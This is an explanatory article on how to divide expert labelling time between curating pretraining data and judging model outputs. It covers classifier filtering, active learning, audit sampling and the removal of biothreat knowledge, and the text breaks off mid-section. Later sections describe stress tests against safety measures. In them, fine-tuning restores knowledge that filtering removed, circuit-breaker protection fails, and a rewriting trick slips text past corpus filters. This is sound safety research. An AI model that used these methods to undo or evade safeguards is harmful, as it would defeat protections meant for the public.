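# Dividing Expert Labelling Time Between Training Data and Model Outputs

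## What can an hour of expert judgement be spent on?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write from text that people have written. The developer adjusts the program until it is good at predicting the text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. A model with only this training can imitate a swindler as readily as a patient teacher, so developers train it further to behave the way they want.

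People can steer a model by judging the text it learns from, writing examples of good behaviour for it, or judging what it produces once trained. Each of these takes time from people whose judgement the developer trusts, and there are never many of them. The fixed number of hours they can give is the developer's oversight budget. An hour spent reading web pages can't be spent reading the model's answers, so the developer has to decide which use does more to align the model.

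In the broad sense, an aligned model does what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. No experiment measures that directly. Researchers who change the pretraining text mostly count unwanted outputs, such as insults, leaked personal details or dangerous technical instructions, or they put the model in a scenario where an AI could deceive people and record what it does. Researchers who work on later training more often measure whether a judge likes the model's answers. For example, *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared ways of dividing an annotation budget and measured helpfulness by how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. A model can do well on any of these tests and still misbehave in situations the test left out.

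### Where a judgement can enter

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. By default, every token counts equally, whether it comes from a chemistry textbook or a racist joke on a forum. A person can read a document and mark it as good, bad or unfit for a specific reason. The developer may then remove the document, tag it, give it more or less weight, or commission a better replacement. This work is called data curation.

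Everything after pretraining is post-training, and it usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. A person writes or approves a demonstration, meaning a prompt together with a good response, and the model learns to reproduce the response by the same next-token prediction as before. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi(y|x)$ the probability that the model gives to that response, training minimises

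$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

averaged over the demonstrations. The loss falls as the expert's responses become more probable. Bad responses appear nowhere in the formula, so a demonstration carries information about what to do and only indirectly about what to avoid.

Experts can also provide preference labels for training by choosing the better of two model responses to a prompt. Collectors often ask how strongly the person prefers the chosen response, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that early work at Anthropic and elsewhere reduced the answer to a binary choice before training. Lambert attributes the success of such limited data to how much easier it is to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. However, the label only compares the two responses, so the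 preferred one may still be wrong.

There are two common ways to train on these labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict the score a person would give a response. In the standard version, the developer fits its scores $r$ so that

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model then generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The person has gone home by this point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves:

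$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before this stage. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the chosen response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to $\pi_{ref}$.

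Preference labels lose value as the model changes. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that the best preference data is on-policy, meaning that the labelled responses come from the current version of the model in training, or at least from the same family of models. Demonstrations and verdicts on corpus documents do not have this limitation, because neither depends on what the model currently produces.

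Expert work in 2026 often mixes these forms. A feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a laid-off copywriter's work on a project where several hundred people invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. The criteria are needed because a financial analysis or an advertisement can't be tested by running it, as code can. Once an expert has written the list, a machine can grade any number of new answers against it, so this part of the job is closer to training a reward model than to writing a demonstration.

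### What 1,000 hours buy

Suppose an expert needs 5 minutes to judge a document, 30 to write a demonstration and 2 to compare a pair of outputs. A thousand hours is then enough to judge 12,000 documents, write 2,000 demonstrations or compare 30,000 pairs.

These timings are suitable only for short texts. In two minutes, an adult reading at 240 words a minute can read a prompt and two answers of around 200 words each, with no time to check a fact. Comparing two legal memoranda, or two long records of an AI agent at work on a software project, might take half an hour. At that rate, 1,000 hours allow 2,000 comparisons, no more than the number of demonstrations. Demonstrations can also take much longer. The copywriter's tasks, with their ideal answers and lists of criteria, took several hours each, and at four hours each, 1,000 hours would cover 250 of them.

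Some hours also produce nothing usable, so a team that counts on 30,000 comparisons will train on fewer. According to Lambert, a typical order of preference data from a vendor takes six weeks and arrives in weekly batches. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

Experts cannot read the whole training corpus. At 240 words a minute, 1,000 hours of reading covers 14.4 million words, or about 19 million tokens at the usual rate of three quarters of a word per token. That is about one millionth of the corpus behind Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024, which Meta put at roughly 15 trillion tokens. Reading all of it once would take about 780 million hours, a year's full-time work for about 390,000 people. A budget of 100,000 hours would still cover only about one token in eight thousand.

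Human labels on pretraining data can therefore matter only if a machine extends them to the rest of the corpus. A corpus classifier does this. Experts label a small sample, a model learns to predict their labels, and it then scores every document, sentence or token in the corpus. With 12,000 labelled documents and 15 trillion tokens, each expert label determines the scores of 1.25 billion tokens on average, and any mistake the classifier learns from that label spreads just as widely.

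A reward model works in much the same way. It learns from a limited set of human judgements and then scores far more text than people could read. Judging data and judging outputs are therefore more alike than they look. In both cases the expert's hours go into training a scoring model, and the choice is whether that model scores the corpus or the language model's own responses. Demonstrations are the exception, because the language model trains on the words the expert wrote or approved. DPO is a partial exception, because it trains the language model directly on human choices, although a machine wrote the responses.

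### What the hour costs

Most published prices per label are for crowd labour, in which many people, selected loosely, do short tasks by following written instructions. Raghavendra and colleagues collected the usual figures: a 2021 estimate of \$0.50 to \$1.00 for a human-written SFT example, and the \$0.67 per preference label that one team paid for Google Cloud's annotation service. When they had GPT-4o do the same kinds of work in February 2025, an SFT example cost \$0.0023 and a preference label \$0.0011.

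If a comparison takes two minutes, the human price of \$0.67 per preference label works out to \$20 an hour. At that wage, the \$0.50 to \$1.00 price of a demonstration pays for a minute and a half to three minutes of writing, which is enough for a sentence or two but far short of a half-hour demonstration. The published prices imply that a demonstration costs about as much as a preference label, or at most twice as much. A 30-minute demonstration actually costs fifteen times as much as a two-minute comparison, so anyone who uses the published ratio to divide expert time will buy too many demonstrations or run out of hours.

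Expert labour is a different market. In an oversight budget, an expert is someone whose verdict the developer would accept over its own first guess, such as a physician on a medical question or a member of the developer's own safety staff on a question about deception. Vendors sell credentials, the closest thing to this that they can advertise. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) showed a median advertised rate of \$50 an hour across 49 platforms, with typical pay between \$35 and \$150. The same job board's *The AI Training Rate Card*, which breaks rates down by type of work, showed a median of \$90 both for mathematics and science roles open to US residents and for testing models for unsafe behaviour. Scarce specialists are paid more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported advertisements offering \$400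 an hour to civil rights attorneys, \$170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to \$120 to software engineers. The title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) suggests that a few people earn even more.

| | Minutes each | 1,000 hours buy | Cost each at \$50 an hour | At \$90 | At \$400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus document judged | 5 | 12,000 | \$4.17 | \$7.50 | \$33.33 |
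| Demonstration written | 30 | 2,000 | \$25.00 | \$45.00 | \$200.00 |
| Pair of outputs compared | 2 | 30,000 | \$1.67 | \$3.00 | \$13.33 |

Pay is a poor guide to how good the judgement is. In the rate card, Surge AI advertised a median of \$300 an hour for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, while Volga Partners advertised \$24. Some of that gap must reflect different tasks and different people within a broad category.

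Developers spend heavily on this labour. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals and sells the data they produce, pays 30,000 contractors more than \$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is a little over \$130 each, or less than three hours at the median advertised rate, so most of them presumably work part-time. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes company documents that put gross revenue at \$614 million for the first half of 2026. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Roughly two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the contractors, and by June revenue was running at \$2 billion a year, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays the same reporting.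 Two thirds of \$2 billion a year is about \$3.7 million a day, reasonably close to the \$4 million payroll figure from August. Chinese developers also buy from American vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate of about \$500 million a year for the six largest.

1,000 hours of expert time costs little compared with these sums. At \$90 an hour the experts receive \$90,000, which Mercor pays out in about half an hour, and a vendor with Mercor's margins would bill around \$135,000. Lambert's example of a smaller contract for preference data is about \$500,000. A leading developer could buy 1,000 hours of credentialed labour many times over. It would find it harder to buy more time from the few people who understand what it is trying to prevent, and for them 1,000 hours may be a real limit.

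In post-training, computing costs little compared with expert labels. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of training on one example at between \$0.00002 and \$0.0003 for models of one to eight billion parameters, three to five orders of magnitude below the price of a human label. Computing costs matter more in pretraining, where a classifier has to run over trillions of tokens and testing whether its labels helped can mean pretraining a model again. This computing doesn't use up the experts' hours, but a small team may exhaust its computing budget before its expert time.

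### Hours, labels and machine-scored tokens

Studies in this area report effort in three easily confused units: hours of human judgement, labels, and machine-scored tokens. The oversight budget limits the hours. The number of labels produced in an hour depends on the task and on who does it. A classifier or reward model can then score as many tokens as computing power allows, with no further human time.

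A paper would report a dataset of 30,000 preferences whether experts, crowd workers or GPT-4o labelled it, so the label count alone is a poor guide to the hours behind it. Experts would need 1,000 hours to produce that many labels at two minutes each. Crowd workers would cost about \$20,000 at the published price. GPT-4o would cost \$33, and the only human judgement in its labels would be whatever went into the instructions.

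In their budgeting experiments, Raghavendra et al. and Wang et al. measure a budget mainly in training examples. Both start by assuming that a demonstration and a preference label cost the same, though they later vary the relative cost. Some of their data is also synthetic. The same number of examples can require very different amounts of expert time. By the timings above, 10,000 examples would take 1,500 expert hours if a quarter were demonstrations and the rest comparisons, and more than 3,800 if the proportions were reversed.

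With pretraining data, the size of the corpus can make the expert effort look larger than it was. A developer can truthfully announce that it has scored every token of a 15-trillion-token corpus for harmful content even if its experts read only 12,000 documents, or 500, or left the labelling to another model. Comparing such a project with an RLHF run requires knowing how many people read how much text, and for how long.

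## How can a few thousand labels steer a corpus nobody can read?

The developer first writes a labelling rule, which experts follow to label a sample. The developer then trains a classifier on that sample, sets a threshold, scores the whole corpus and audits the outcome. Only writing the rule, labelling the sample and auditing the outcome take expert time.

A written rule is rarely enough on its own. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) gave annotators an existing scale for the educational value of web pages. Some annotators in a pilot still partly misunderstood the task, so the team added a training session before the main study.

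The classifier is usually small, because it has to run over the whole corpus. A common design uses an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers that reflects its content, then fits a simple scoring function to those numbers. Another tool, fastText, needs less computing and works from the document's words and short phrases. Scoring is practical even for a very large corpus. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) scored 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to running 250 chips for a day.

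Each document gets a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a document is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful documents but also flags more harmless ones.

### What small error rates do to a billion documents

Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. At the chosen threshold, the classifier catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

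| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Total | 10,890,000 | 989,110,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.9 million harmful documents and about 10 million harmless ones, and it misses 100,000. Its recall, the share of harmful documents that it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, is only 8%:

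$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.083$$

Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flagged documents to be harmful, that error rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Deleting every flagged document would remove 1.1% of the corpus and cut harmful documents from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. A developer with text to spare may be happy with that. But the wrongly flagged documents probably cluster in subjects the developer wants the model to know, because a classifier for bioweapons material will wrongly flag microbiology lectures far more often than recipes.

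Accuracy, the share of all documents classified correctly, is useless here. The classifier above gets 99.0% of documents right, but one that flagged nothing would get 99.9% right. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a similar problem in an Arabic-language project, where two quality classifiers had high accuracy on one set of human-labelled documents but an F1 score of 0. F1 combines precision and recall, and a score of 0 means that neither classifier correctly identified a single high-quality document.

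### Finding the rare documents

If the experts spend their 1,000 hours labelling 12,000 documents drawn at random from the corpus above, about 12 will be harmful, though an unlucky draw might contain only six. At 12, finding each harmful example takes more than 80 hours of reading. If the team sets aside a third of the labels for testing, it has about eight harmful examples to learn from and four to measure recall with, so a single document changes the measured recall by 25 percentage points.

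Stratified sampling avoids most of this waste. The team divides the corpus using a signal that is easy to compute, such as keywords, the source website or a language model's rough classification, and samples more heavily from the parts where harmful text is more likely. Suppose a keyword list matches 5 million documents, including 600,000 of the million harmful ones. Labelling 6,000 of the matches would find about 720 harmful documents, while labelling 6,000 documents from the rest of the corpus would find two or three.

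The classifier now has plenty of harmful examples, but nearly all of them contain the keywords, and the two or three that don't have to represent the other 400,000. It is hard to predict how a keyword will bias the sample. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of a search for news about contraception. Coverage that uses the term "birth control" leans heavily towards Catholic perspectives, even though the term looks precise.

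In active learning, the team trains a first version of the classifier, uses it to pick a batch of unlabelled documents for people to label next, and retrains it with the new labels. The usual method is uncertainty sampling, which picks the documents whose scores are closest to the boundary between harmful and harmless. According to *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022), most published work finds that active learning reaches a given accuracy with fewer labels than random sampling, especially when one class is rare.

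Part of the gain comes from better harmless examples. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) compared uncertainty sampling with a stratified sample that could draw on every rare example in the data, an advantage no real team would have. Uncertainty sampling still scored more than 10 points higher on average precision, which measures how near the top of a ranking the rare examples come, so it must have found more informative examples of the common class.

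Active learning needs some examples to start from, though. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) warns that when the target is extremely rare, standard methods may use up the entire labelling budget before finding one example. Annotators can avoid this by searching for the first examples themselves, but that brings back the keyword problem.

Silcock and Löwe tested whether active learning corrects a lopsided starting set. One task was to find hate speech against any religious group, which made up about 1.3% of a set of social media comments. The starting set held 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 others. Each method then chose 1,000 more comments to label over ten rounds. Uncertainty sampling produced a classifier that found 2% of the hate speech against other religions, compared with 17% for random selection. Discriminative active learning, which picks documents that look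 least like anything already labelled, did best at 55%.

The F1 scores barely showed this. Discriminative active learning scored 0.16 and random selection 0.13, and neither was significantly worse than the best method. Precision stayed below 0.2 for every method. In a second task, with news topics, the biased start hardly mattered, and every active method found at least 86% of the missing topic. Harmful web text is probably more like the hate speech task, because it takes many forms and has unclear boundaries. In the worked example it is also more than ten times rarer.

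### Google's few hundred expert labels

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how a Google Ads team used well-chosen expert labels to train a model to spot ads that break policy, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of the ads Google handles. A language model first labelled a large set of ads from a written description. The team clustered the ads labelled clickbait and the ads labelled benign separately, then looked for places where the clusters overlapped. Experts judged pairs of ads that lay close together but had opposite labels. The team used some of the experts' labels to train the model and the rest to test it, and repeated the cycle until the model stopped improving, which took six rounds on an easier task and five on a harder one.

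The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters when the target is rare. Two people who each flag 5% of ads at random will agree on about 90% of them, and their kappa will be 0.

For comparison, the team trained the same two models, small versions of Google's Gemini, on about 100,000 crowd labels per task. The versions trained on expert labels used about 450 for the easier task and 250 for the harder one.

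| Agreement (kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd labels with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model's agreement with experts rose by 55 to 65%. The smaller model did only as well with 450 labels as with 100,000, but that is still a large reduction in labelling. Krause and Chang add that bigger models in production have needed up to 10,000 times less data with no loss of quality, but they give no scores for these models.

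Experts judged about 1,050 ads across the two tasks, including the test examples. If two experts judged every ad and each spent two minutes on it, the labelling took only about 70 hours of expert time.

It is harder to say what caused the gain, because three things changed at once. Experts replaced crowd workers, confusing cases replaced ordinary ones, and policy-breaking ads rose from about 5% of the training set to about 40%. Having crowd workers label the same few hundred ads would have separated the effect of expertise from the effect of case selection, but Krause and Chang report no such test. They report that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd data reliably. The experts on the harder task fell just short of that, but the larger model still improved.

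### When agreeing with people makes a worse filter

Krause and Chang could aim for agreement with experts because their system has to reproduce the experts' verdict. For general text quality, agreement with people can be the wrong target. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *DataComp-LM*, a large study of how to filter web text for pretraining.

Sixteen English-speaking AI graduate students and professors volunteered to label 499 documents as good or bad for training a language model. The documents were drawn at random from web text that had already passed rule-based filters. The instructions were to look at the tests the model would be given, consider whether the document would help with open-ended requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and check for harmful content. Three people labelled each document, and the majority decided its label. At five minutes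 each, the 1,497 judgements would have taken about 125 hours.

The annotators agreed with one another 71% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 281 of the documents. Corrected for chance, the 71% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.42 at best, roughly half the value Krause and Chang ask for.

Li and colleagues then measured how well various filters matched the majority labels. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one. Random scoring gets 50%. AskLLM, which prompts a language model to say whether a document is helpful, matched the labels best, at about 82%. The best and the worst of the fastText filters both scored about 73%.

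The team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on roughly the top 15% of documents ranked by each filter, then tested them on CORE, a set of 22 language tasks scored so that random guessing gets 0% and perfect answers get 100%. Models trained on the AskLLM data scored about 28.5%, while those trained on data from several fastText filters scored more than 31%. Models trained with no quality filter scored 27.5% in the main comparison. Choosing a filter by its agreement with people would therefore have led to the wrong choice, and would not have separated the best fastText filter from the worst.

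One likely reason is that people judge documents one at a time, while a model learns from the whole collection. The hundredth clear explanation of photosynthesis looks as good to a reader as the first but teaches the model much less. Li and colleagues suspect that human curators would build too narrow a dataset, but did not test this.

Common ideas about which sources are good can also be wrong. A model with about 7 billion parameters scored 35.7% on CORE when its training data was selected by a fastText filter trained to recognise Wikipedia articles. The score was 41.0% when the filter was instead trained on instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

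There is also a mathematical reason. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied filters that learn to tell a small trusted set from the raw web. An ideal classifier of this kind gives document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{trusted}(x)}{p_{trusted}(x) + p_{web}(x)}$$

where the two $p$ terms are the probabilities of meeting such a document in the trusted set and on the raw web. A document can therefore score highly because it is unusual on the web, even if it is only moderately typical of the trusted set. The filter works mostly by throwing out common junk. Models trained on the filtered text did better on tests, yet with strict filtering they often became worse at predicting the trusted set itself. A person who asks whether a page is well written makes no such comparison with the rest of the web.

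Newer evidence supports human judgement more strongly. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares DataComp-LM's fastText filter and the FineWeb-Edu classifier with two of the company's own classifiers. On a small, hand-picked set of clearly good and clearly bad documents, the two outside classifiers had ROC-AUCs of 0.65 and 0.52, and the company's best had 0.91. That classifier also produced the best training data, which let models reach the same performance with about a quarter less compute than data from the DataComp-LM filter.

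Two differences could explain why the studies disagree. Reflection AI tested agreement on clear-cut documents, while Li and colleagues used random ones, many of which their annotators disagreed on. Reflection AI also measured success by how well a model predicts unseen web text, while Li and colleagues used test questions. A team that filters for quality still has to train small models on the filtered data to find out whether its labels helped.

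### Does the same problem affect safety labels?

Someone who calls a document good training data is predicting its effect on test scores, and may be wrong. A chemist, however, is well placed to judge whether a document contains a workable route to a nerve agent, because that depends only on the document itself. A classifier that matches the chemist's labels therefore finds the documents the developer is looking for.

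It is less certain that removing those documents will make the model safer. That is a prediction about training, and the chemist can't confirm it by reading the documents, just as Li and colleagues' volunteers couldn't tell by reading which documents would raise a CORE score.

Broad safety rules also produce noisy labels. When people sorted difficult prompts into safe and harmful for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), their kappa was 0.55, and their labels matched an existing dataset's on only 72% of the prompts. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20% of samples. Both results come from prompts and chatbot data rather than web pages, but they suggest that "harmful" is too loose a rule for labelling a corpus. Labellers would agree more often on "contains steps for producing a toxin on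 this list", but that rule would miss every toxin that isn't on the list.

### Letting a language model do the labelling

Many large quality classifiers learn from labels written by language models. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of their corpus, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. At five minutes a page, people would have needed about 38,000 hours to do the same. The team trained a small scorer on 410,000 of the labels and kept documents that scored at least 3, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The scorer had an F1 of 82% on the remaining 50,000 pages, but that figure measures only how well it matched Llama's scores, and both models could be wrong in the same way.

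Researchers still use the recipe. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies it to German text, using 500,000 model-labelled documents and separate scorers for coherence, information value and educational quality.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether such scorers respond to style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Between 5 and 7% of the rewritten text passed a filter that had rejected the original, depending on which of three classifiers they used. A malicious author could use the same method to get text into a corpus, which matters more for a safety filter than for an educational one.

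The model's labels were part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students score 100 documents using the same instructions as Llama, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

Ali and colleagues used a small set of human labels to choose language models for large-scale labelling. Fifteen annotators scored 511 documents, and each document received three scores. To cover the whole scale, the team included 100 documents at each level from 0 to 4 and the 11 it could find at level 5. It then ranked language models by how closely their scores followed the human ordering. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, did much worse than the others. The team used three of the strongest models to label 14 million documents in 35 languages, then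 trained small scorers on samples of 500,000. On average, these scorers matched the human ordering slightly better than the models that had labelled their training data.

That project needed 1,533 human judgements, or about 128 hours at five minutes each. DataComp-LM's volunteers made almost the same number. Reflection AI similarly revised the instructions for a language-model judge until the judge reached a kappa of 0.82 on the hand-picked documents, then had it label several hundred thousand more. The company drew these from a pool of 522 million and gave extra weight to rare formats and to documents that an older classifier had rated middling or better.

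This approach is attractive for oversight because 12,000 expert labels are far more than any of these teams used to check a judge. But a few hundred documents test the judge only on the kinds of text they include. If none of them presents a dangerous procedure as fiction, for example, the judge may miss that disguise in millions of documents, and the classifier will learn to miss it too.

### Auditing what the classifier missed

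Checking a sample of the flagged documents takes little expert time. In the worked example, experts could read 400 of the 10.9 million in about 33 hours. They would find around 33 harmful ones, which would put precision between 6 and 11%.

Checking for misses is much harder, because only about 1 in 9,900 unflagged documents is harmful. If the experts used all 1,000 hours to label a random sample of 12,000 unflagged documents, they would find about one miss on average, with about a 30% chance of finding none. If they found none, there could still be nearly 250,000 misses at 95% confidence, and recall could be as low as 78%.

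The team can do better by reading more documents from just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. It has to record each document's chance of selection, so that a document with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000 documents in the estimate. Labels left over from active learning are unsuitable for this estimate. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* points out that active learning uses the classifier to choose documents, so their mix of harmful and harmless differs from the corpus's. The statistical corrections that Silcock and Löwe discuss work only if every document had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

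Sampling near the threshold also does little to find harmful documents that the classifier scores close to zero. For example, a classifier that recognizes only one kind of hate speech may score other kinds this low. To test for such misses, experts can collect a few hundred harmful documents in as many forms as they can think of and count how many the classifier flags. This gives a recall figure for the forms of harm they included. Reflection AI's hand-picked set serves a similar purpose for quality, with deliberately awkward cases such as well-written documents on taboo subjects.

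## What does removing flagged text from pretraining achieve?

A developer may remove text to keep the model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a virus more infectious. It may also want the model to have fewer examples of bad conduct to imitate, such as racist abuse or stories about AI systems that deceive people. Filtering is fairly good at keeping out dangerous knowledge, as long as nobody supplies the missing text later. The results for bad conduct are mixed, and in some experiments toxic text in pretraining made the model easier to correct afterwards.

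### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages from the DataComp-LM corpus, with scientific papers and instructions mixed into the last 50 billion. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts about virology and genetics that are harmless in themselves but overlap with what a weapon-maker would need.

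The filter started from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had selected for an earlier benchmark. Llama 3.3 extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of them, and the team kept 6,178 terms as a blocklist. Any document containing at least two of these terms counted as suspect. The strong filter deleted every suspect document, which removed about 34.5 million web pages (8.4%) from the main stage. The weak filter did the same in that stage, but for the last 50 billion tokens it used a classifier to review the suspect documents and kept about half of them.

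O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original biology questions right, so they left out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. Guessing gets about 25% in both versions.

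| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering reduced general ability slightly or not at all. The weak filter's apparent gain came almost entirely from one reading test, so it is probably a quirk of that test or of the training run.

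However, general tests can miss a lot of what a filter removes. For example, the weak filter removed an article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues believe that their filters flag many harmless documents, but they did not measure the error rate on the corpus itself.

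Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained a model from scratch on the remaining text, describing its size only as medium. It answered 30.8% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered text. Since guessing gets 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. By the same calculation, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed between 42% and 50% when the answer options were shown. Anthropic's model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose, but its mathematics results were noisy.

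As in *DataComp-LM*, good test results did not guarantee a good filter. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test with, so they had Claude, Anthropic's model, write harmful and harmless ones. A large version of Claude, given a written definition of harm, had an F1 score of 0.96 on these documents, and the small classifier scored 0.94. But a filter that combined the two slightly raised the trained model's weapons score. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. Testing on a few hundred real documents labelled by experts might have exposed the problem before pretraining.

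Both projects deleted whole documents, which wastes useful text when a long page has one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, and tested two ways of doing it. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens visible as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also hides them from the model by replacing them with a placeholder.

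They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. Models this small can't show any real weapons ability, so medicine served as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models.

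The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Claude graded their written answers to health questions as at least ten times less correct. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The models lost a little ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep, and no visible ability in other sciences or the humanities.

### Can fine-tuning put the knowledge back?

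When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can train it further, or fine-tune it. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, which amounted to two passes over the 24,453 expert-selected papers. Those papers include the sources of the exam questions. The researchers report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing post-training methods.

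One of those methods was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. That protection soon failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reached a much less reassuring result with medical knowledge. It fine-tuned filtered models on papers from PubMed, a biomedical database, and counted the tokens each model needed to predict other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

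| Defence | Fine-tuning tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2,090,000 |

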